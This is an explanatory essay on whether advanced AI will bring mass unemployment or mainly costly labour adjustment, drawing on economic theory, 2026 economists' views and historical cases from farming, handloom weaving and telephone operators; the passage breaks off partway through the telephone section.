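# Labour adjustment or mass unemployment: which is the main social problem of advanced AI

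## The two positions and the terms they use

Technological unemployment is joblessness caused by machines or software taking over work that people used to do. The worry is much older than the computer, but artificial intelligence (AI) has revived it because AI systems now write, program and analyse, tasks previously left to people. Two positions dominate the discussion. Many economists hold that AI will not leave a large share of people permanently without work, and that the serious problem is adjustment, the slow and costly process by which workers, firms and regions move from automated work to other work. Others reply that AI could become a general substitute for human labour, in which case displaced workers would not find good jobs to move into.

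In this debate, mass unemployment means many years of unemployment at the level of a severe recession, which is about 10 percent or more in the United States. According to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*, the Great Depression is the only time the US rate has stayed above 10 percent for an extended period.

### What the unemployment rate counts

The American rate comes from a monthly household survey, and it measures something narrower than the everyday word suggests. Under the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)*, unemployed people are those who had no job in the survey week, could have started one, and took at least one active step towards finding one in the previous four weeks, such as sending an application. People on temporary layoff who expect a recall need not search. Reading job advertisements does not qualify as searching, and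 neither does taking a training course. A single hour of paid work in the week makes a person employed. Anyone who is neither employed nor unemployed is outside the labour force, and the rate is then

unemployment rate = unemployed ÷ (employed + unemployed) × 100.

Suppose a town has 94 people in work and six looking for it. Its unemployment rate is 6 percent. If three of the six stop looking, the rate falls to 3 in 97, or about 3.1 percent, though nobody has found a job. This is called labour-force exit, and it can make a bad labour market look as if it is recovering. Retraining can have the same effect, because a laid-off clerk who takes a full-time course and doesn't apply for jobs is no longer counted as unemployed.

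The bureau also publishes broader measures. The broadest, U-6, adds people who want a job and have looked in the past year but not in the past month, as well as part-time workers who want full-time hours. U-6 still excludes someone who stopped looking two years ago. That person does lower the share of all adults who are in work, but this share also falls when people retire or stay longer in education.

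None of these figures shows how many people lost a job. A displaced worker is someone whose employer cuts their job, and gross job loss is the total number of jobs cut. The net change in employment is the number of jobs created minus the number cut. If firms cut two million jobs and create two million others, the net change is zero, but up to two million people have had to change occupation, industry or town. Economists call this movement reallocation.

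The number of workers displaced by AI can be much larger than the rise in unemployment. According to Market Signal's *Goldman Sachs Exchanges* (2026), a summary of a podcast, Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about 9 percent of US workers, some 15 million people, over a ten-year transition, while unemployment rises by less than one percentage point in any year. Fifteen million over ten years is 1.5 million a year. If each of them needed six months to find new work, about 750,000 would be out of work at any moment, a little under half a percent of the workforce. This result depends on how long they take to find work and on whether there are new jobs for them.

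The word "jobless" can refer to at least four different futures. In the first, unemployment rises by a point or two while displaced workers search for jobs, then comes back down. In the second, it reaches 10 percent and stays there. In the third, everyone who wants work finds it, but only because pay has fallen far enough for employers to want them, so the unemployment rate stays low while many households grow poorer. In the fourth, people leave the labour force, with older workers retiring early and younger ones living with their parents, and the unemployment rate might even fall. A forecast of "no mass unemployment" rules out only the second.

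### Three claims in one position

The adjustment position combines three claims that people usually state together. The demand claim is that employers will go on wanting roughly as many people as want work, whatever AI takes over. The transition claim is that the main harm occurs during the transition, through months without work, lost pay and towns losing their main employer. The policy claim is that governments should therefore concentrate on how fast and how fairly the transition happens.

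Any of these claims can be true without the others. Demand for labour could hold up and the transition could still be nearly painless, if automation went no faster than people retired, or the harm could be permanent, if displaced workers never left the worse jobs they moved into. The transition could be the worst part even if demand never recovered, provided that people had some other income to live on afterwards. Somebody who accepts both the demand claim and the transition claim may still reject the policy claim, because they think a displaced worker gains most from a booming economy, which is a matter for the treasury and the central bank. Pessimists have no reason to oppose the policy claim outright either, since if human labour is going to lose its value, it is better for that to happen slowly.

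### The same argument from 1821 to 1966

The English economist David Ricardo held something close to the adjustment position for years and then publicly gave it up. He had believed that if machines put some stocking-makers out of work, the owners of the capital that had employed them would hire them to make something else. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Machinery Question, The*, he recanted in a chapter added in 1821 to the third edition of his main book, *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. In that chapter he called the substitution of machinery for labour "often very injurious" to workers and gave a worked example.

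An employer has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 is in food and other necessities that he pays out as wages. In an ordinary year his workers produce goods worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year he sets half of them to building a machine. At the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500, so he is as rich as before. But after he takes his usual £2,000 profit, only £5,500 remains for wages, so his capacity to employ people has fallen by more than half.

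The example assumes, as was common at the time, that employers pay wages from a stock of goods they have already saved. It also assumes a sudden change, as Ricardo pointed out. He had supposed a machine "suddenly discovered, and extensively used" to make the principle clear, whereas real discoveries are gradual and mostly affect where new savings go. He expected those savings to restore the demand for labour before long, and he opposed discouraging machinery because capital would move abroad. The recantation is therefore milder than its reputation suggests. Ricardo had shown that machinery could harm workers and that economists had been wrong to dismiss this, but he had not predicted a permanent surplus of workers.

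More than a century later, John Maynard Keynes gave the adjustment position its best-known phrase. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he described technological unemployment as the result of finding ways to save labour faster than finding new uses for it, and called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". In the same essay, he expected living standards in advanced countries to be four to eight times higher within a hundred years, and the need for work to shrink so much that people would share out what was left, perhaps in a fifteen-hour week. He therefore held the transition claim without the demand claim, although people often quote the phrase as a promise that the jobs come back. He feared that people would eventually not know what to do with their time.

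The dispute took its modern political form in the United States in the 1960s. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of academics, activists and writers that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Johnson a memorandum. Its signatories argued that "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines, would give almost unlimited output with less and less human labour. Because most people got their income through a job, they argued, the link between work and the right to consume was breaking, and the government should guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right. They also distrusted the official unemployment rate, then around 5.5 percent. They estimated that more than eight million people wanted work and had none, while the official count was four million because it left out the many who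 had stopped looking.

Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress that same year to study the question. Its members included the economist Robert Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and the head of IBM. In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), they reasoned that unemployment falls only if output grows faster than the labour force and output per hour combined, after allowing for any fall in hours worked. Growth in output per hour had risen from 2 percent a year before 1947 to 3.2 percent afterwards, but the commissioners blamed the high unemployment of the late 1950s on weak demand. Output growth had slowed from 5.2 percent a year in 1947–53 to 2.4 percent in 1953–60, and they calculated that another 0.4 points a year would have stopped unemployment rising. "Technology eliminates jobs, not work," they wrote, meaning that technology affects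 which workers lose their jobs, while total demand determines how many people are unemployed and for how long.

Events supported the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress. Unemployment kept falling after the tax cuts of 1964, reaching 4.1 percent at the end of 1965, which is hard to reconcile with an economy that was running out of work for people. Spending on the Vietnam war was about to push it lower still. For the present debate, it matters that the commission's mandate was to look only ten years ahead, and that it expected demand to keep up "given adequate public policies". Although the commission rejected the memorandum's diagnosis, it recommended a floor under family income and government jobs for people whom no one else would hire.

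### Who holds what in 2026

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, argued for the adjustment position at a technology conference in New York in May 2026. "AI will not bring mass unemployment," he said, according to Lichtenberg's *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (2026), "but it will change most jobs." He expects lawyers, consultants and finance partners who spent decades acquiring elite credentials to lose, above all, status, and he thinks losing status hurts people more than gaining it pleases them. He also estimated that government, higher education, health care and nonprofits, which he puts at 40 to 50 percent of US GDP, will be "very slow to adjust", so he expects AI to raise growth only from 2 percent to 2.5 percent a year. These figures are rough estimates from a keynote. Slow adoption would spread displacement over a longer period in those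 sectors, but it would do little for the lawyers and consultants, most of whom work elsewhere.

The economist Guy Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, defines more exactly what he is denying. By persistent mass unemployment he means something on the scale of 2009–13 or worse, for longer, and he is "reasonably confident (not 100% sure)" that AI will not cause it. He is equally confident that the gross disruption will be large and the net effect small, with costly moves and falling wages for the workers concerned and many new openings for others. He expects change across the whole economy to take years and probably decades, through an irregular series of transitions, some of them rapid. He thinks more of the disruption will come from changes in the tasks within jobs than from workers moving between jobs. Berger also asks people who predict both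 explosive growth and mass unemployment what all the extra output will be used for. That is a fair challenge, though an economy could presumably spend a great deal on data centres and machines without hiring many people. Berger advises readers not to trust confident long-run predictions, including his own.

*Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?* (MIT News, 2026) is an extract from a debate that the Wall Street Journal published on June 28, 2026 between three economists: David Autor of MIT, Martha Gimbel of the Budget Lab at Yale, and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia. Autor defended the demand claim. "Technology automates, it complements and it creates new expertise and new work," he said, and he did not expect human judgment and empathy to lose their economic value. His sentence covers three terms that recur throughout the subject: automation, where AI does a task in place of a worker;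 augmentation, where it helps a worker who still does the task; and new tasks, work for people that did not exist before.

Gimbel and Korinek had set out their differences that spring in a New York Times article, which also ran in the Oman Observer as *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026). Gimbel thought the pressing question about the shock was "how painful is it going to be?" She also thought the debate focused too much on what the technology can do, noting that hospitals kept paper records for decades after they could have digitised them. Korinek worried that the American safety net was designed to help people through temporary shocks, whereas this one might be more permanent. He told Transformer that intelligent machines will also be able to learn any newly invented jobs and do them more efficiently than people, which would leave workers "nothing to switch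 to".

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, trace such disagreements to two questions: when AI will do many work tasks reliably, and how many new jobs will appear and how quickly. Two people can therefore expect no mass unemployment for different reasons. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, whom the Carnegie researchers class among "the patient", estimated in late 2024 that AI would take over or heavily assist only about 5 percent of jobs within a decade. A forecast like his would be wrong if AI spread quickly. Autor's could still hold in that case, but it would be wrong if the new work did not appear or if AI did that work too.

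Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, is among the more alarmed forecasters. He said in 2025 that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within one to five years, while Goldman Sachs expected a rise of about half a percentage point, according to Transformer. Unemployment at the level Amodei described would count as mass unemployment only if it lasted.

Several economists have grown more worried. Alex Imas of the University of Chicago told the New York Times that he changed his mind in late 2024, when OpenAI released a model that could reason through problems step by step. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution found that she no longer needed students for basic research. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed an open letter warning of a transformation larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution. The letter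 listed "large-scale job displacement" among the risks (text in ABC News, *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact*, 2026). Displacement is a gross measure, so Autor and Korinek could both sign a letter that used the phrase. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), Jason Furman wrote that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the 35-person White House Council of Economic Advisers did when he ran it, and that "unrealistic denials of risks" were hindering an honest discussion.

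Some opinion has moved the other way. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, long one of the economists most convinced of AI's importance, said in August that there was "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction", though he expected entry-level jobs to suffer, according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026). Dean Baker (2026), in *It's Running Out of Workers Day at the Washington Post!*, doubts that the shock will be unusual. He argues that the careful studies project a smaller boost to productivity than the technology boom of 1995 to 2005 gave. If he is right, AI will cause neither mass unemployment nor an adjustment much harder than those American workers have already been through.

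## How new work has replaced automated work

The demand claim rests largely on the record of past automation. Machines have taken over much of the work that Americans did in 1900, yet many more Americans have jobs today. Economists usually explain this in three ways: cheaper products sell in larger quantities, buyers spend the money they save on other things, and new technology creates tasks that nobody did before.

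### The lump of labour fallacy

The amount of work in an economy changes, because people who produce more also earn more, and their spending creates demand for other people's work. Economists often answer fears about automation by pointing to the lump of labour fallacy, which the St. Louis Fed's *Examining the “Lump of Labor” Fallacy Using a Simple Economic Model* (2020) defines as the belief that an economy has only a set quantity of work to share out. If that were true, every task that went to a machine would leave one fewer for people, and every newcomer to the labour force would push somebody else out.

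This shows that the economy does not necessarily have one job fewer when a machine takes over a job. But the amount of work could still grow too slowly, in the wrong towns, or only at wages well below the old ones. Pessimists like Korinek can also accept that the amount of work has no limit and still expect machines to do most of it more cheaply than people.

### From cheaper products to jobs elsewhere

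Suppose a cloth industry employs 1,000 people, and a new machine halves the labour that each yard requires. Suppose also that wages are the industry's only cost and that competition forces firms to pass the saving on, so the price halves too. What happens to jobs then depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If *e* is constant, halving the price multiplies sales by 2 to the power *e*. Each yard now takes half the labour, so

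employment after ÷ employment before = 2^*e* × ½ = 2^(*e* − 1).

The same machine can reduce or increase employment, depending on how much more buyers purchase when the price falls. With *e* = 0.5 the factor is 0.71, and about 290 of the 1,000 workers lose their jobs. With *e* = 1 employment stays the same, and with *e* = 2 it doubles.

The second channel follows from the same calculation. When *e* is 0.5, customers buy 41 percent more cloth but spend 29 percent less on it. Since wages are the only cost in this example, customers save exactly what the 290 workers used to earn. If they spend the savings on restaurant meals, and wages are the only cost there too, the money pays for 290 restaurant jobs. When *e* is 2, customers spend twice as much on cloth, so the 1,000 extra cloth jobs are offset by job losses in the industries they buy less from. Total employment stays the same in every case,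 and people have more cloth.

Employment is less likely to grow in real industries, where wages are only part of the cost. If wages make up half the cost of cloth, halving the labour needed to make it cuts the price by a quarter, and with a demand elasticity (*e*) of 2, employment falls from 1,000 to about 890. The industry would gain jobs only if the elasticity were above 2.4. The money that customers save may also go to products that need few workers, or to firms far from the closed mill. *Automation and Taxation* (2021) adds that mismatched skills and other frictions can slow rehiring. If households and firms neither spend nor invest the money, it creates no jobs, which is why the national commission of 1966 put so much weight on total demand.

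### Why an industry gains jobs first and loses them later

The elasticity changes over an industry's life. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), the economist James Bessen traced employment in American cotton cloth, steel and cars over up to two centuries. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed roughly three times as much labour. Employment later fell, from over 300,000 production workers in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011 in textile mills of this type, and from over 500,000 to 100,000 in steel. Imports took some of those jobs, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

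His explanation goes back to the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who observed in 1844 that people put the same good to uses of very different value. Cloth, for example, is worth much more as a first set of clothes than as curtains. A customer buys cloth for every use that is worth more to her than the price. Suppose the values of these uses are spread evenly between $0 and $10 a yard, and output per worker doubles repeatedly, halving the price each time.

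| Price per yard | Share of possible uses that people buy for | Employment (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| $8 | 20% | 100 |
| $4 | 60% | 150 |
| $2 | 80% | 100 |
| $1 | 90% | 56 |

The first doubling of productivity creates jobs because cloth had been too expensive for most uses. By the third doubling, people already have nearly all the cloth they want, so the productivity gain mostly reduces employment. Bessen estimates that the elasticity of demand fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars.

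Bessen calls these estimates very rough. His curves fit the past closely, but he drew them with hindsight, and nobody in 1910 could have predicted when the car market would become saturated. To apply his work to AI, we would need to know which services people now buy as sparingly as they bought cloth in 1810. Legal advice may be one of them, but payroll processing probably isn't. Bessen notes that the number of paralegals grew as software for searching legal documents for evidence came into wider use.

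All of this assumes that people still do part of the work. Bessen compared the 271 occupations in the 1950 census with those of 2010 and found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance he could attribute largely to automation. When a machine does the whole job, extra sales create no work in that occupation, however elastic the demand. For that reason, and because demand becomes saturated, he limited his argument to the next ten or twenty years. He wrote for a 2017 conference, so the first ten years are nearly over.

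### The task model

The third channel, new tasks, needs a different kind of model. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a list of tasks divided between workers and machines. An industry's wage bill is the value of its output multiplied by the labour share, the fraction of that value paid to workers. Automation lowers the labour share by moving tasks from people to machines (the displacement effect), but it also raises output by cutting costs (the productivity effect). New tasks for people raise the labour share again (the reinstatement effect).

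In a hypothetical industry with output worth $100 million, people do 60 of 100 equally costly tasks and so earn $60 million. If machines take over ten of those tasks, the labour share drops to 50 percent. If lower costs then raise the value of output by 10 percent, workers earn half of $110 million, or $55 million. Output would have to grow by 20 percent to restore the original wage bill. But if output stays at $110 million and five new tasks for people replace five older ones that machines were doing, the labour share rises to 55 percent and the wage bill to $60.5 million.

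Mediocre machines can therefore harm workers more than excellent ones. A machine that costs only slightly less than the person it replaces causes just as much displacement, but it saves so little money that there is almost no productivity effect to offset it.

In the model, automation always lowers the labour share, while new tasks always raise both the labour share and the demand for labour. The second result follows partly from the definition, because Acemoglu and Restrepo define new tasks as those in which people have a comparative advantage over machines. The model does not guarantee that such tasks will appear, and if machines did the new tasks too, there would be no reinstatement. *Technology and jobs* (2022), a systematic review, gives the office computer as a past example of a technology that created new tasks, in programming, maintenance and data management. Firms that supply a new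 machine or its parts may also hire. According to the review, these mechanisms are hard to tell apart in the data.

### The move out of American farming

Farming offers the longest good record of new work replacing automated work. People who can afford more food do not eat proportionally more, so higher productivity was bound to reduce farm employment. According to *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005), agriculture employed 41 percent of the American workforce in 1900, 21.5 percent in 1930, 16 percent in 1945, 4 percent in 1970 and 1.9 percent in 2000. Families spent a shrinking share of their income on food, and the rest of the economy employed the workers farms no longer needed.

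Half of that fall came before 1930, yet for most of those years the number of people on farms hardly changed. Olmstead and Rhode, in *Farms and Farm Structure*, put the farm population between 30.5 and 32.5 million from 1910 to 1940. Farming's share fell because other industries were growing. But farm families had many children, so the farm population stayed steady only because many of them left each year.

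The Depression interrupted the movement off farms. Between 1931 and 1933, about three quarters of a million more people moved to farms than left them. The number of tractors kept rising, from 920,000 in 1930 to 2.4 million in 1945, but people could not leave for city jobs that did not exist. Once the post-war boom provided those jobs, more than 15 million people left farming between 1945 and 1960, about as many as remained in 1960. *Farm Population Estimates for 1910-62*, by Banks, Beale and Bowles, shows that the outflow was still 929,000 people a year in 1959–62, or 6.1 percent of the farm population, including people living on places that stopped being farms.

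Young people accounted for much of the movement out of farming. In Missouri in the 1930s and Texas in the 1940s, people under 25 were the most likely to leave, while older farmers tended to stay until they retired or died. In 1910, 29 percent of farm operators were under 35; by 1997 only 8 percent were. The pattern is international. In *The Human Side of Structural Transformation*, Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo (2021) used censuses and surveys to follow successive generations of men aged 25 to 59 in dozens of countries. They found that about 40 percent of the shift out of agriculture came from new generations being less likely to farm than their elders, which they attributed mainly to more schooling. That 40 percent includes men who left their fathers' farms at 18, for example. Most of the rest came from men who changed their work in mid-career, even though the transition was slow.

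Some farm families changed occupation without moving. By 1970 more than half of farm families had income from work off the farm, and by 2002 93 percent did. Nonwhite tenants, most of them in the South, had less choice. They operated 718,000 farms in 1920, 521,000 in 1940 and 86,000 in 1959. Landowners in the cotton states gave up sharecropping during these years, and tenants had no land to sell when they left.

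After the war, farming's share of employment fell by about half a percentage point a year for 25 years. Briggs forecasts that 9 percent of workers will lose a job to AI over ten years, which is nearly twice that pace. The comparison is loose because the fall in farming's share also includes people who never started farming.

### Job titles since 1940

The farm record shows that people found other work but gives little evidence of how much of that work was new. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) measured this in *New Frontiers* with the index that US census clerks use to classify the job descriptions people write on their forms. When a description that fits no title in the index keeps appearing, the clerks refer it to managers, who add it if it is distinct and common enough. The economists compared successive editions from 1930 to 2018, each with about 35,000 occupational titles, and discarded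 new titles that only reworded existing ones, such as "software applications developer" when "software developer" was already listed.

Their lists of new job titles include airplane designers for 1950 and cybersecurity analysts for 2018. The lists also include tattooers, sommeliers and drama therapists, who owe their jobs more to rising incomes and changing tastes than to any invention. About 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in titles added since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent in production work.

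The 60 percent figure is approximate. The census does not publish the number of people in each title, so the economists assumed that if 30 of an occupation's 100 titles were new, 30 percent of its workers were in new work. When they checked this against complete records from 1940, occupations with more new titles did have more people in those titles, but by less than the assumption implied. A new title is also often a speciality within an old trade, such as solar electrician. *What makes new work different from more work?* (2026), the MIT Stone Center's summary of a later paper by the same economists, gives a lower figure for a shorter period, with 18 percent of workers in 2011–2023 holding jobs introduced since 1970.

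They compared the text of US patents since 1920 with two descriptions of each occupation. They classed a patent as augmentation if it resembled what the occupation produces, and as automation if it resembled the tasks its workers perform. For example, a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails matched the titles of beauty workers, and a 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine matched the tasks of mail handlers. Their most important result for the AI debate is that new job titles appeared where there was more augmentation, while automation did not predict them. To test whether these links were causal, they used breakthrough inventions from two decades earlier to predict patents. Augmentation still led to new work and higher employment in the occupation, while automation reduced employment and produced no new work.

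In occupations that automation shrinks, replacement jobs depend on other inventions and on demand, not on the automation itself. Competition from Chinese imports slowed the appearance of new job titles in the occupations it affected, and changes in the population's age mix sped it up in occupations where they raised demand for services.

The types of new jobs have also changed. Until 1980, many were in middle-paid factory and clerical work. Since then, they have been mainly in well-paid professions and, for people without a degree, in low-paid personal and health services. In the 2026 paper, Autor and colleagues found that new work goes disproportionately to younger and more educated people, even within the same occupation and industry. A 55-year-old typist whose job disappears is therefore unlikely to get a new job in cybersecurity.

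### Weaker reinstatement since the late 1980s

Acemoglu and Restrepo used their model to explain why American employment had grown more slowly in the three decades before they wrote. They found more displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with less reinstatement and slower productivity growth. They inferred changes in tasks from changes in the labour share within industries, so anything else that reduced workers' share, such as greater market power for employers, could look like automation in their figures.

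Counts of job titles give conflicting evidence on whether the creation of new work has slowed. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), which uses the data behind *New Frontiers*, titles added in the 1980s accounted for 3.8 percent of labour in 1990, and titles added in the 1990s for 11.4 percent in 2000. The 2018 figure was 9.9 percent, but it covers titles added over eighteen years, which suggests a slowdown after 2000. An earlier count by the economist Jeffrey Lin, which used different base lists, found that new work fell from 8.2 percent in 1990 to 4.4 percent in 2000, a period in which the other series tripled. There is somewhat better evidence that automation has become more damaging to employment. Autor and colleagues found that its negative effect on demand for the affected occupations had grown over the past four decades, while the benefit from augmentation had not, though they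 caution that their patent measures are too crude for a firm conclusion.

None of this produced mass unemployment. The US unemployment rate was below 4 percent in 2018 and 2019, after thirty years of the weaker reinstatement that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe. An economy can evidently replace automated work less well than it used to and still employ nearly everyone looking for a job, while pay and labour's share of income suffer.

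Work animals on American farms are one case in which new work did not replace automated work. Farms had 21.6 million work animals in 1900 and 3 million working horses and mules in 1960. Food output grew and the country became much richer, but no new tasks appeared in which a horse was cheaper than an engine. People fared better because there was other work that machines could not do, growing incomes paid for it, and most families had a generation or more to prepare their children for it. New work has regularly replaced automated work in the past, but this depends on those conditions and is not guaranteed.

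## How an occupation disappears: handloom weavers and telephone operators

American farming shrank slowly enough for many families to leave it between one generation and the next. Handloom weavers in Britain and telephone operators in the United States had less chance to adjust, because a single machine could do most of their job. Their histories also allow a comparison between people already in an occupation (incumbents) and those who would have started their careers in it (entrants).

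### Hand spinning and handloom weaving

Before the factories, people made cloth at home. Women and children spun wool, flax or cotton into yarn, and weavers made the yarn into cloth. Around 1770, at least several hundred thousand women and children in Britain earned money by spinning, and by some estimates more than a million did. Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning frame in 1769. Within about a generation, factory yarn was so cheap that a woman spinning at a wheel could earn almost nothing.

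The spinners left few traces in the records, because nobody counted the unemployed and most of these women had fitted spinning around housework and farm work. The mills needed far fewer workers, often in other districts. Labourers' households lost their second income, which the parish sometimes partly replaced with poor relief. In modern terms, many of the women left the labour force.

Weavers at first gained from the same machines. Cheap yarn made cloth cheaper, people bought much more of it, and hand weaving was still the only good way to make it. The usual estimates, based on surviving piece rates and contemporaries' guesses, put the number of cotton handloom weavers at about 180,000 in 1806, about 240,000 in the 1820s, about 120,000 in 1840 and little more than 40,000 in 1850. Their pay fell much earlier. A weaver who earned about 20 shillings a week in 1806 earned about 8 in 1820 and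 6 in the early 1830s. Food prices also fell after the Napoleonic Wars, but weavers in the early 1830s could still buy less than half as much with their pay as in 1806.

Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820, so machines cannot explain most of the early fall in pay. The trade was overcrowded because a loom was cheap, a beginner could learn plain weaving in weeks, and discharged soldiers, Irish immigrants and weavers' own children kept joining. The number of power looms then grew to about 100,000 by 1833 and 250,000 by 1850, which kept pay from recovering.

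Low pay also slowed the adoption of power looms. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, an economic history, hand-weavers of cheap cloth earned so little that there was "scarcely any saving in machine production". Suppose a power loom can weave a piece of cloth for 4 shillings, including the cost of the machine. A hand-weaver who used to charge 5 can keep the work by accepting just under 4. When a better loom brings the cost down to 3, he has to accept just under 3. The occupation survives, but each improvement in the loom lowers the most a hand-weaver can earn.

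Many weavers accepted these terms because their alternatives were poor. Power-loom factories preferred women and adolescents, whom they could pay less than a grown man. A weaver of 45 had a loom, a cottage and a skill worth nothing in another trade, and if he moved to a town he might lose his claim to poor relief. At home the whole family could help and he kept his own hours. *The Industrial Revolution* describes a struggle between two ways of organising industry, with the handloom weaver as the last survivor of cottage production. The power loom also spread unevenly, because it suited some materials and qualities of cloth better than others. Cloth that sold in small quantities or changed quickly with fashion stayed with hand-weavers for longer, and some of them could reasonably hope to outlast the machine.

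### The Engels' pause

Weavers were an extreme case, but British wages in general grew slowly in these decades. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named the period after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in the 1840s that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose by 12 percent. His annual growth rates show that wages stopped growing after 1800. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent.

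| Period | Output per worker, growth per year | Real wage, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Allen calculates that the labour share fell from about 60 percent of national income in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth. The profit share rose from 20 percent to more than 40, and the annual return on capital rose from about 10 percent to more than 20.

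He explains this with a model in which new techniques raised output only if somebody also paid for mills, machines, and housing for the people who moved to the towns. Extra workers were a poor substitute for capital. His model puts the elasticity of substitution between the two at about 0.2, so if wages rose by 10 percent relative to the cost of capital, firms would increase capital per worker by only 2 percent. Owners of scarce capital could therefore collect most of the gain from new technology. Workers saved almost nothing, but capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, so high profits paid for more investment. By about 1850 the capital stock had caught up with the technology, and wages began to rise along with output.

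Allen fitted his model only to how income was divided in 1770 and 1860, yet it also reproduces the timing of the pause, which counts in its favour. Other historians blame the pause on bad harvests, the wars with France and the Corn Laws, which kept grain prices high until 1846. Allen suggests that these were incidental, since his model works without them. But the model could fit well without the Corn Laws even if they did make bread more expensive.

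Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, disputes both the size of the gap and its meaning. He recalculates the rise in output per worker between 1780 and 1840 as 39 percent and finds that the wage series Allen actually used rose by 18 percent, which shrinks the gap by more than a third. Some other estimates remove it almost entirely. Crafts cites Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, who estimate that real wages rose by 35 percent, and Gregory Clark, who estimates 46.5 percent. But he sees no good reason to prefer either estimate to Allen's series, and Allen also rejects Clark's figures.

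Crafts's main objection is that living standards and the labour share depend on different prices. A worker's standard of living depends on what his wage buys, which is mostly food and rent, while the labour share depends on his wage relative to the price of what he makes. If the price of cloth halves while a cotton worker's pay and the price of bread stay the same, he is no better off, but his employer has to sell twice as much cloth to pay him. Cotton goods and other exports did become much cheaper in this period. Crafts finds that wages, divided by the prices of what Britain produced, kept up with output per worker over the long run. He estimates that the labour share rose slightly, from 55.8 percent in 1800 to 60.2 percent in 1860, whereas Allen estimates that it fell to 44.4 percent. Profits still rose as a share of national income, but the increase came out of landowners' share.

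Crafts therefore doubts that machines held wages down. Output per worker had grown by only 16 percent in the fifty years to 1820, so there was little extra income to share. Population growth had also tripled, from 0.36 percent a year before 1770 to 1.13 percent. He estimates that such an increase would have cut real wages by about a quarter in earlier centuries, yet they rose by 12 percent. On this view, the new technology may have prevented a large fall in British workers' living standards.

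Allen and Crafts agree that average real wages grew slowly for about two generations, and more slowly than output. They disagree about whether the difference went to capitalists. Crafts's reading of the national accounts uses better price data, which were not available in 2009, and makes the period a weaker precedent for AI enriching owners at workers' expense. It doesn't change the evidence about the weavers, who earned far less than the average. Neither series measures unemployment.

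### American cities switch to the dial telephone

The evidence on telephone operators is much better. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) studies what happened when AT&T, which dominated the American telephone network, replaced its operators with machines. In the early 1920s AT&T was the country's largest employer, and about half of its workers were operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Nearly all of them were white women born in the United States, most of them young, and AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940. The job paid better than much of the other work open to young women. Up to 40 percent of operators left each year, and Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that nearly 14 percent of white American-born women born around 1900 did the job at some point.

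Mechanical switching let callers connect their own calls. Each turn of a dial sent electrical pulses to the exchange, where they moved a series of selectors until the circuit was complete. A local telephone company needed two or three years to prepare an exchange, but the changeover itself took a few minutes. Operators still handled long-distance calls, information and emergencies.

Cities switched to dial telephones at different times, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the machines from that of other changes. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, switched in March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross collected such dates from AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They concentrated on 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, because these usually switched all at once. By 1940, 261 of them had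 switched. Using the censuses of 1910 to 1940, they measured how young women's work changed in each city after the switch and compared this with the change in cities that had not switched.

The comparison would mislead if AT&T had automated first where jobs were plentiful. The economists found that a city's population explained the timing far better than anything else they measured, and that before the switch, young women's employment had not been rising faster in the cities that automated. Adjusting for each city's expected job growth did not change their results.

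### Young women who came after the switch

After a switch, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. Among white American-born women of that age who had jobs, the share working as telephone operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, from an average of about 3 percent. Since women stayed in the job only briefly, the number who lost the chance to hold it was several times larger than the number of jobs lost.

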